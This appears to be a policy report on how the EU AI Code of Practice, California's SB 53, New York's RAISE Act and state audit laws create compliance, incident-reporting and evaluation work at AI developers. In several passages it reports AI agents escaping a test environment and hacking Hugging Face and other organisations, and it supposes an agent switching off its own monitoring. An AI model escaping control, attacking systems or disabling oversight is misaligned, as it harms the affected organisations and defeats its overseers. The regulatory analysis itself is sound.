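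Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this was new to the companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) matches the measures in the Code's third draft with passages from leading companies' public documents. This method works well for published safety frameworks, but it would miss an internal audit team that a company hasn't mentioned in public.

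### Incidents and records

Signatories must also report serious incidents involving their models to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The time they have for the initial report depends on the harm:

| Harm the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days |
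| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The Code counts these periods in days and others in business days, so weekends appear to be included. A company that learned on a Friday evening that its model had helped to disable a power station would have to report by Sunday evening. It therefore needs people on call. If each person takes one week in five, the rota needs five people, although a developer could train its existing security staff to do this.

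The initial report has to describe the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The final report includes an analysis of the root cause, such as which inputs led to the harmful output and which safeguards failed. An engineer or evaluator has to reconstruct this from records, and the Code warns that a company may lose the necessary information if it waits until after an incident to start collecting it.

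Deciding whether an incident is serious enough to report can be difficult too. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be for a company to have to report it.

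Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the law required a report of the Hugging Face break-in but may not cover future incidents. This uncertainty creates work for lawyers, who may have only a couple of days to decide whether an incident must be reported.

Companies must keep incident records for at least five years and documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. A developer that releases a model in December 2026 must still be able to find its test results in December 2036, when most of the people who ran the tests may have left. The Code lets a company keep its records of decisions in different places until the AI Office asks for them. This reduces filing work at first, but could make it very laborious to answer a request.

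### Which jobs the duties call for

The table matches each duty with a kind of job. Its last column is a guess about a developer that has a good testing team but few compliance staff.

| Duty | When | Kind of job | Would it need a new post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | By release; answers to downstream providers within 14 days | Technical writer, support engineer | Seldom |
| Safety framework | Before release; review at least every 12 months | Risk policy specialist, forecaster | Perhaps one |
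| Model Report | By release; usually every six months for the most capable models | Technical writer who understands evaluations, programme manager | Probably, because the work recurs |
| Risk oversight | Continuous | Board committee member | No |
| Risk ownership | Continuous | Head of research or product | No |
| Risk support and monitoring | Continuous | Chief risk officer, risk analysts | Yes, if the head of research also runs safety |
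| Risk assurance | Continuous | Head of internal audit, auditors | Yes, if the company has no internal audit |
| Incident reports | First report within 2 to 15 days | Incident manager, lawyer, engineer who traces causes | Perhaps, depending on the security team |
| Record-keeping | For 5 or 10 years | Records or compliance analyst | Seldom full-time |
| Requests from the AI Office | By the date in the request | Regulatory lawyer | Probably at least one |

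Most of these are compliance roles by any definition. Writing the Model Report and tracing the causes of incidents come closest to evaluation, because they require people to interpret what a model did. Governance posts are needed per company, not per model, so a developer that doubles its releases needs more report writers but still only one chief risk officer.

### Enforcement and changes to the rules

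Daws (2026) reported on 31 July 2026, in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. Matching existing practices to a list of legal duties is typical compliance work. The timing suggests that OpenAI did it because the Commission would gain the power to enforce the duties, through its AI Office, two days later.

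The AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The limit is the higher of the two amounts, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. A dozen compliance staff would cost a tiny fraction of that, so a developer that thinks enforcement is at all likely has a strong financial reason to employ them.

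The AI Office's first formal requests for information, in August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents providers of general-purpose models, saw them as a change from the previous year's cooperative approach, because the AI Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready. His role gives him an interest in presenting the requests as demanding. His firm is also an example of how developers contract out compliance work. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, which could lead to more questions for companies.

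*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on the whole industry. The paper also notes that only official European standards create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, and that none yet exists for general-purpose models. Following the Code is therefore good evidence of compliance but not proof. Lawyers still have work to do, even at signatories, and some of the documents may need rewriting when a standard arrives.

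The most serious test of the rules concerns the hacking incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model attacked three other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

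By 6 December 2026, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies but had not opened them. Stanciuc reported that it might open them that month or in January, while a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil-society groups had urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

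The outcome is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, which covers incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act, so the Code may not settle the matter. If the Commission's argument succeeds, developers will need risk managers and incident staff to oversee their internal experiments as well as the models they sell.

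## California's SB 53

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, whereas the EU Code of Practice sets standards for a developer's tests. SB 53 therefore creates less work for people who test models and more for people who draft the rules and check whether the company follows them.

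### The duties and who bears them

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute, in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

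- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrower than the EU list. It omits harmful manipulation, so a developer covered only by California's law would need no specialists in that risk. It also excludes the earlier example of a criminal gang using a model to break into hospitals, unless the model ran the attack largely by itself and did far more damage.

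| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year |
| Transparency report at release | Basic facts about the model | Also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send the state summaries of any assessments, by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
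| False or misleading statements | Banned on catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | Also banned on whether the developer follows its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation; notice of rights | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalties under the law | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The safety framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. The law does not stop a developer from weakening its framework, as long as it does so openly.

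A smaller frontier developer's transparency report consists of items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, which a product manager could list in an hour. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, give the results and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

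The quarterly summaries of internal-use risks may create less steady work than they seem to, because a large developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing.

The incident duty has a high threshold. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
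- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53's first category of reportable incident does not cover the theft of a model if nobody is physically harmed, while the EU Code requires a report of such a theft within five days. A developer still needs someone to compare an incident with these definitions and record why the company did or did not report it.

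The whistleblower rules protect employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which closely matches the work of an internal evaluation team. These employees can report dangers or breaches of the law to the Attorney General. A large developer must also let them report anonymously inside the company, update them every month on its investigation and tell its directors about the reports every quarter. Legal or compliance staff have to run this internal reporting channel.

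These rules protect people in other jobs less. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A product engineer who happens to see a dangerous test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An outside evaluator also appears to fall outside the new protections because they are not the developer's employee.

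Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation. Smaller frontier developers have duties but face no fines under the law for ignoring them, although employees who suffer retaliation can sue them. Most of the financial pressure to hire compliance staff therefore falls on a handful of large companies.

### Does the law require testing?

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it "approaches" assessing whether its models have dangerous capabilities, and then to do what it has described. Unlike the EU rules, it does not impose a duty to perform model evaluations. However, the statute defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so one with no method of assessment would probably not qualify.

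An assessment does not have to involve testing the model, so a company could in principle interview experts instead, or argue that a new model is too similar to an old one to need fresh tests. The law sets no minimum time, sample size or elicitation standard, and requires no qualifications for evaluators. It also lets developers use no outside evaluators, as long as they disclose this.

Under SB 53, a test becomes a legal duty once a developer promises it in its framework. Suppose one developer commits to an uplift study with 128 volunteers before every major release, while another commits only to assessing biological risk by methods it considers appropriate. The first developer breaks the law if it skips the study, so it has to pay for recruiters, supervisors and graders. The second can comply by testing its model on a few hundred biology questions, which takes perhaps a week of an engineer's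 time.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less. Specific commitments create testing jobs, but they also give the Attorney General something definite to enforce, so a cautious lawyer will prefer vaguer wording. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said of the companies, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

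A serious argument for this design starts from a dilemma described in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). Governments that act too early may lock in ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. The companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check their claims.

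Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is insufficient for risks this large. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles for governing frontier AI, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. Unless someone can and does compare a company's promises with its conduct, the law gives the company little reason to test well or to employ people who can.

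### The work of making and keeping promises

Publishing binding promises creates work for policy writers, evaluators and lawyers. Someone has to draft the framework and find out from evaluators what they can do before every release, even when a launch is running late. Lawyers then have to consider how the Attorney General might read each sentence. For example, a promise to "test models that show a substantial increase in capability" would exempt many minor releases that a promise to "test every model" would cover.

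Before each release, someone also has to check whether the company followed its framework. This person might list every promise that applies, find the evidence for each, and stop the launch or at least warn an executive if a test is missing. The job resembles internal audit and also requires enough technical knowledge to recognise when a test does not match its description.

A statement creates liability if it is materially false or misleading. Suppose a system card states that a model is below the company's threshold for biological risk, but the evaluators know they never switched off the model's refusals, so the result may understate what it can do. If the card omits this, it could mislead readers about a catastrophic risk even though the test score is accurate. A lawyer with no technical background would be unlikely to notice the omission.

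The law excuses a developer's false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. It has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its own framework, although the penalty depends on severity. A company that forgot a promised test is therefore still liable. This makes routine checks more valuable, along with records, which can show that a test took place and that a statement was reasonable when the company made it.

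A rough calculation gives an idea of how much labour this involves. Assume that 20 promises apply to each release, that a developer makes five releases a year and that each promise takes half a day to check:

20 promises × 5 releases × 0.5 days = 50 days.

If each of four summaries for the state takes 10 days and the yearly review of the framework takes 20, the total is 110 days, or half a person's working year. These figures are invented and leave out legal review and incidents. Still, one full EU assessment came to 240 person-days on similarly rough assumptions. SB 53 alone seems likely to add a few people at each large developer, many of whom will already be working on EU compliance.

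### How the audit requirement disappeared

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. According to the security company ObjectSecurity, the bill would have required annual independent audits and carried much higher penalties than SB 53.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 was meant to put into law. A Stanford Law School (2025) analysis from late August 2025 listed a section of the bill on an audit requirement planned for 2030, but the version Newsom signed in September did not include that requirement.

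By then, a California State Assembly committee analysis was describing the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. The legislature also removed the Attorney General's power to update the law's definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

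Only two disclosure duties remain from the audit requirement. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, and its transparency reports must state how far outside evaluators took part. These disclosures might embarrass a company into paying for outside evaluation, but the law doesn't require it to hire auditors. California addressed auditors in separate laws in 2026.

### The first year

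The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers' safety frameworks and transparency reports are public, but their incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot count them or judge their quality. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first anonymised report on incidents in 2027, but the law requires no similar report on the internal-use summaries.

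The state can't verify much either, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive and review documents but gives it no power to test a model or demand the raw results behind a summary. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They consider some basic questions unresolved, such as how detailed a framework should be and which companies the rules should cover.

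Checking claims also creates jobs in government. Michael Chen worked on the Carnegie study at the University of Oxford and has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services. One hire is very weak evidence, but it is the kind of hire one would expect if the office has to read technical assessments.

So far the most visible checking has come from a nonprofit, the Midas Project, which first accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February 2026 over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability as high. The nonprofit argues that, under OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that it believed it was complying with the law. The Attorney General's office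 told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A second set of allegations, in September, shows even more clearly how a document can become a liability. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for the four risks that must be assessed under the EU Code, and to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk. Forlini reported that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

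OpenAI had evaluated these models under its Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. The company said this framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. It also said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

If OpenAI had the evidence for some of the missing tiers, the fault there was largely a paperwork error that a compliance analyst with a checklist could have caught. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss-of-control risk, so OpenAI might have needed evaluators to do new work. The company could also argue that its promise on manipulation is not binding in California, because manipulation is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

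The possible penalty is modest, though SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, there would be 12 violations and a maximum of $12 million. Even $12 million is only 2.4% of $500 million, the annual revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, though it would pay for a compliance team of the size the law seems to need.

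The first year also showed the limits of incident reporting. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is understandable given the law's definitions, since there were no reports of deaths or injuries and nothing suggested damage near $1 billion. The closest fit is probably the category for models that deceive their developer to escape controls, but a company could dispute whether the agents deceived anyone. A reporting duty that excludes such an attack gives developers little reason to expand their incident teams.

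### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which are older and much broader than SB 53. The suit does not appear to rest on SB 53 itself, but the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, so the state might be able to use a breach of SB 53 as a supporting ground.

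The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that its agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported the allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

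None of this has been proved in court. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

SB 53 provides for civil penalties, but the older laws also let the state seek court orders to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, as it does in this suit. The older laws' penalties are much smaller per violation than SB 53's, at $2,500 for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation, the total could be far larger.

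The suit matters to compliance staff because the state is using OpenAI's public assurances about safety against the company. A company that wants to avoid such a case needs people to check its safety claims whether or not SB 53 applies, so SB 53 does not account for all of those jobs. The investigation also required staff time. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and in his complaint he dismisses the response as public information, "self-serving" blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A company answering such a subpoena needs lawyers, and engineers who can find and explain its incident records.

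### Proposals for a testing duty

The attack has also increased support for a stricter law. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wanted the state to toughen a law the company had once opposed. On 18 November, Newsom's administration published recommendations that would go much further than disclosure.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for the state to set baseline standards itself and to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and verified plans for shutting models down. If the legislature adopted them, a developer could no longer limit its testing obligations by writing a vague framework. It would have to pay outside evaluators throughout a model's life,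 and it would probably need more evaluators of its own to prepare for their tests.

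## New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of its duties from SB 53, including the safety framework and the transparency report. Its main addition is a permanent supervisor that can write new rules and charge developers for its running costs. The supervisor may affect jobs more than any single duty in the act, because companies must answer to it all year round.

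### How the act changed

The legislature passed the act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quotes her objection that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

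Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals and replaces the text she had signed in December and moves the effective date to 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so companies gained about nine months to prepare.

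The new text defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%. A developer's first violation can now cost it up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The December text required a "safety and security protocol", which the new text replaces with a safety framework. A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* found the two similar in concept, with more emphasis on risk assessment in the framework. A company that had started drafting a protocol early could probably reuse much of its work.

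Many early summaries describe an outdated version of the act and would mislead a compliance officer who relied on them. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audit duties that the final act does not impose and gives a start date of 1 July 2027, which is six months late. A summary on JD Supra, a site that republishes law firms' articles, has developers sending incident reports to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, which are the wrong agencies. The law firm Jones Walker described protections for employees who report dangers, but the final act has none.

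### The dropped audit

An earlier draft, A6453-A, would have required outside audits of large developers' compliance. Kilpatrick's summary refers to that draft, but S. 8828 identifies the text that became law in December as A6453-B. The final act does not require outside audits, only the two disclosures about outside assessors that California also requires.

The best-documented arguments for a lighter law are about the act as a whole. Hochul wanted more specific obligations. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment with California because it would reduce "patchwork policy" and make expectations clearer for companies operating in several states. An audit duty that California did not share would have worked against that aim, but neither argument is evidence that audits themselves are a bad idea.

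The case for audits is that the state otherwise depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported in November on a proposal to require independent audits by state-licensed auditors. The proposal would also let regulators look more closely at how companies develop models, and potentially limit the computing power they use. Other states have already passed audit laws. Without an audit requirement, the RAISE Act doesn't force developers to buy outside labour, so its direct effect on jobs is confined to the developers and the state.

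### What New York adds

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state agrees to |
| Body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
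| Power to make rules | No broad power | Yes, including rules that require more reporting |
| Registration and fees | None | Both, for large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | None in the act |

The 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Someone could write that in an hour, and the developer can file an amended version later.

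It can be hard to decide whether an incident must be reported. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday morning that one of its agents has switched off the software monitoring it, which could be an ordinary fault or a deliberate deception. In California, engineers would have two weeks to study the agent's records and try to reproduce what it did. In New York, the report is due on Thursday morning if Monday's facts already support a reasonable belief that the incident qualifies. The developer therefore needs an engineer who can investigate at once and a manager with the authority to decide whether to report. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to set up procedures for telling a technical bug from a critical safety incident.

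The shorter deadline probably creates few jobs at companies that have signed the EU Code, since they already need people on call to meet its two-day deadline for reporting disruption of critical infrastructure. New York is stricter when someone has died, requiring a report within three days, while the Code allows ten. Reports should also be rare, because New York shares California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and California officials decided that even the Hugging Face attack did not qualify.

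Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), large developers must also file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving official inquiries. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. A missing or false statement can cost the company $1,000 a day.

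This takes a lawyer little time, but the accompanying fees fund government jobs. The department divides the full cost of administering the act among the large developers. The act requires the shares to be "pro rata" but doesn't specify the measure. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally (both figures are invented), each would pay $500,000. The office can therefore grow without relying on general taxation.

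New York's higher penalties for repeat violations give developers more reason to check their promises than California's do. In the dispute over OpenAI's 12 missing risk tiers, California's maximum would be $12 million if each tier counted separately. The same count under the New York act would give

$1 million + 11 × $3 million = $34 million.

Under the December text, it would have been $340 million. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers.

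### Why a supervisor may create steadier work

When a state enforces a law only by lawsuit, a company that complies can go years without hearing from the state. It needs good records in case the Attorney General investigates, but most of the legal work comes in a burst after something has gone wrong. A supervisory agency can also ask questions before there is a problem.

For example, a developer might send the New York office a quarterly summary of the risks from using its models internally. An official notices that the summary leaves out a coding agent covered in the previous one, and writes to the company's contact. The contact has to find the evaluator who assessed the agent, ask what changed and have a lawyer check the reply. Four such inquiries a year, at five working days each, would take 20 days. Monthly inquiries would take 60 days, compared with the 110 estimated earlier for California's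 routine checks and reports. The work would suit a permanent regulatory affairs employee who understands evaluations but doesn't need to run them.

The office's power to make rules adds to this work, because a company has to track proposed rules, comment on them and change its procedures if the office adopts them. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the office consider extra reporting requirements, such as for information after a critical incident. Such a rule could make the short initial report more like the EU's final incident report, which requires an engineer to trace the cause.

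The choice of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, could also matter. Davis Wright Tremaine says the department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade. Jones Walker describes its cybersecurity enforcement as aggressive and contrasts the choice with California's use of an emergency services agency. If the department supervises AI developers in the same way, those companies will need staff used to dealing with regulators, and banks already employ many such people.

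However, the RAISE Act does not expressly let the new office inspect developers or test their models. The office can impose penalties itself only over disclosure statements and fees, and must refer other cases to the Attorney General. The extra rules the act mentions concern reporting and publication, so they would more readily create work for writers and lawyers than for testers. Hochul has said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting models down. Such safeguards would require engineers, but may well need a new law.

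*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. One report could then serve several states, which could spare developers some duplication, though more officials could read it and ask questions.

### Hiring before the start date

The clearest evidence of hiring so far comes from the state itself. Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in January 2026. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment on 21 September, little more than three months before the act takes effect. Marc Gilman, the deputy director, will oversee the act's introduction. He is a technology lawyer who teaches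 compliance at Fordham Law and was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. New York began with a compliance specialist rather than someone who tests models, which fits an office whose first tasks are registration and reporting.

Attorney General Letitia James is also recruiting. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes a new unit that will enforce state AI laws, investigate potential harms and help develop policy. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, will lead the unit, and further hiring was under way in November.

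The RAISE Act does not account for all of these jobs. James's unit will also enforce other AI laws, and DIGIT has a much wider remit. JD Supra's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* connects DIGIT with laws on social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots. Gilman's position is easier to attribute to the act, because introducing it is a central part of his job.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. Registrations will be weak evidence of developers' hiring, since a company can name three existing employees as its contacts. A job advertisement that mentioned the RAISE Act would be better evidence, but most of the duties in it would probably also apply in California. Only tasks such as dealing with DIGIT or meeting the 72-hour deadline would be specific to New York.

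The office does not have to make rules before January, because the act already contains the main duties. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the department must give notice of proposed rules and take comments before adopting them. A draft rule would therefore create work for developers' lawyers first, and for other staff only if the office adopted it.

### The federal attempt to override state laws

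About a week before Hochul signed the original act, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. The order announced a task force to challenge conflicting state laws in court. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that a later White House framework also called for overriding state laws, including those that regulate AI development. The firm warns that the New York and California laws could be "prime targets".

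The order does not cancel the RAISE Act. That would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and either could come long after January 2027. The dispute was still open in September 2026, when Spangler quoted Hochul calling Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility". A White House official replied that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation.

Despite the uncertainty, New York has amended the act, appointed Gilman, opened the registration portal and started to recruit enforcement staff since the executive order. The federal threat may have slowed hiring, but budgets and approvals can also slow recruitment at a new office.

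It is harder to judge whether developers have delayed hiring. Law firms have advised them to prepare while watching for federal action. Davis Polk recommends reusing procedures from California and checking that incident reporting can meet New York's deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests asking the office to let developers submit summaries of internal-use risks less often, which would reduce the work. This advice shows what lawyers consider prudent but not whether their clients have followed it, and law firms earn money from compliance work.

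A developer has the strongest reason to delay hiring for a job that would serve only New York, such as managing its dealings with DIGIT. An existing lawyer or an outside firm could do that work until the dispute is settled. The developer has much less reason to delay hiring someone to write risk assessments or investigate incidents, because it would still need that person for the EU rules even if Congress or the courts overturned every state law.

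## Audit laws and the shortage of auditors and regulators

Frontier AI rules can also create jobs at the organisations that audit developers and the agencies that supervise them. California and New York do not require developers to use an outside auditor. Illinois will require one from 2028, and lawmakers in Massachusetts and Congress have proposed stricter schemes. All of these schemes would need people who can evaluate frontier models, whom developers also want to hire.

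The companies that build the models also decide what counts as passing a test, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out, and the argument for outside audits starts there. Publishing more information would only partly solve this problem. The paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many key details should stay confidential and take expert judgement to interpret. Someone independent therefore has to examine them in private and publish a conclusion outsiders can trust.

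### Three audit schemes

| | Illinois | Massachusetts | Federal FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders would judge | Whether the developer kept its own promises | Compliance, and how dangerous the models are | Compliance and, at the largest developers, whether safety practices are good enough |
| How often | Every year | Audit every year; evaluation at least every 120 days | Audit every year; assessment report at least every six months |
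| Status in early December 2026 | Law; audits start on 1 January 2028 | Passed by the Senate only; lapses on 5 January 2027 without a deal | Introduced in the House; unlikely to pass this Congress |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), it takes effect a year after the rest of the law, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

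*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes an Illinois auditor's job as checking whether a developer has complied with its own standards. This closely resembles the internal checks that California's law encourages, so someone trained in ordinary auditing could do much of it with a model evaluator's help. If the developer's framework is vague, both would have little to check.

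The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to an economic development bill, would require much more technical work. It combines a yearly compliance audit with an independent evaluation at least every 120 days. The evaluators would have to assess each kind of catastrophic risk and the models' ability to automate AI research. They would also review the developer's own risk report and say whether its method was rigorous, whether its redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with its conclusions. They would then have 30 days to publish their report. This work calls for specialists like those the EU Code describes, who must also be willing to contradict a large client in public.

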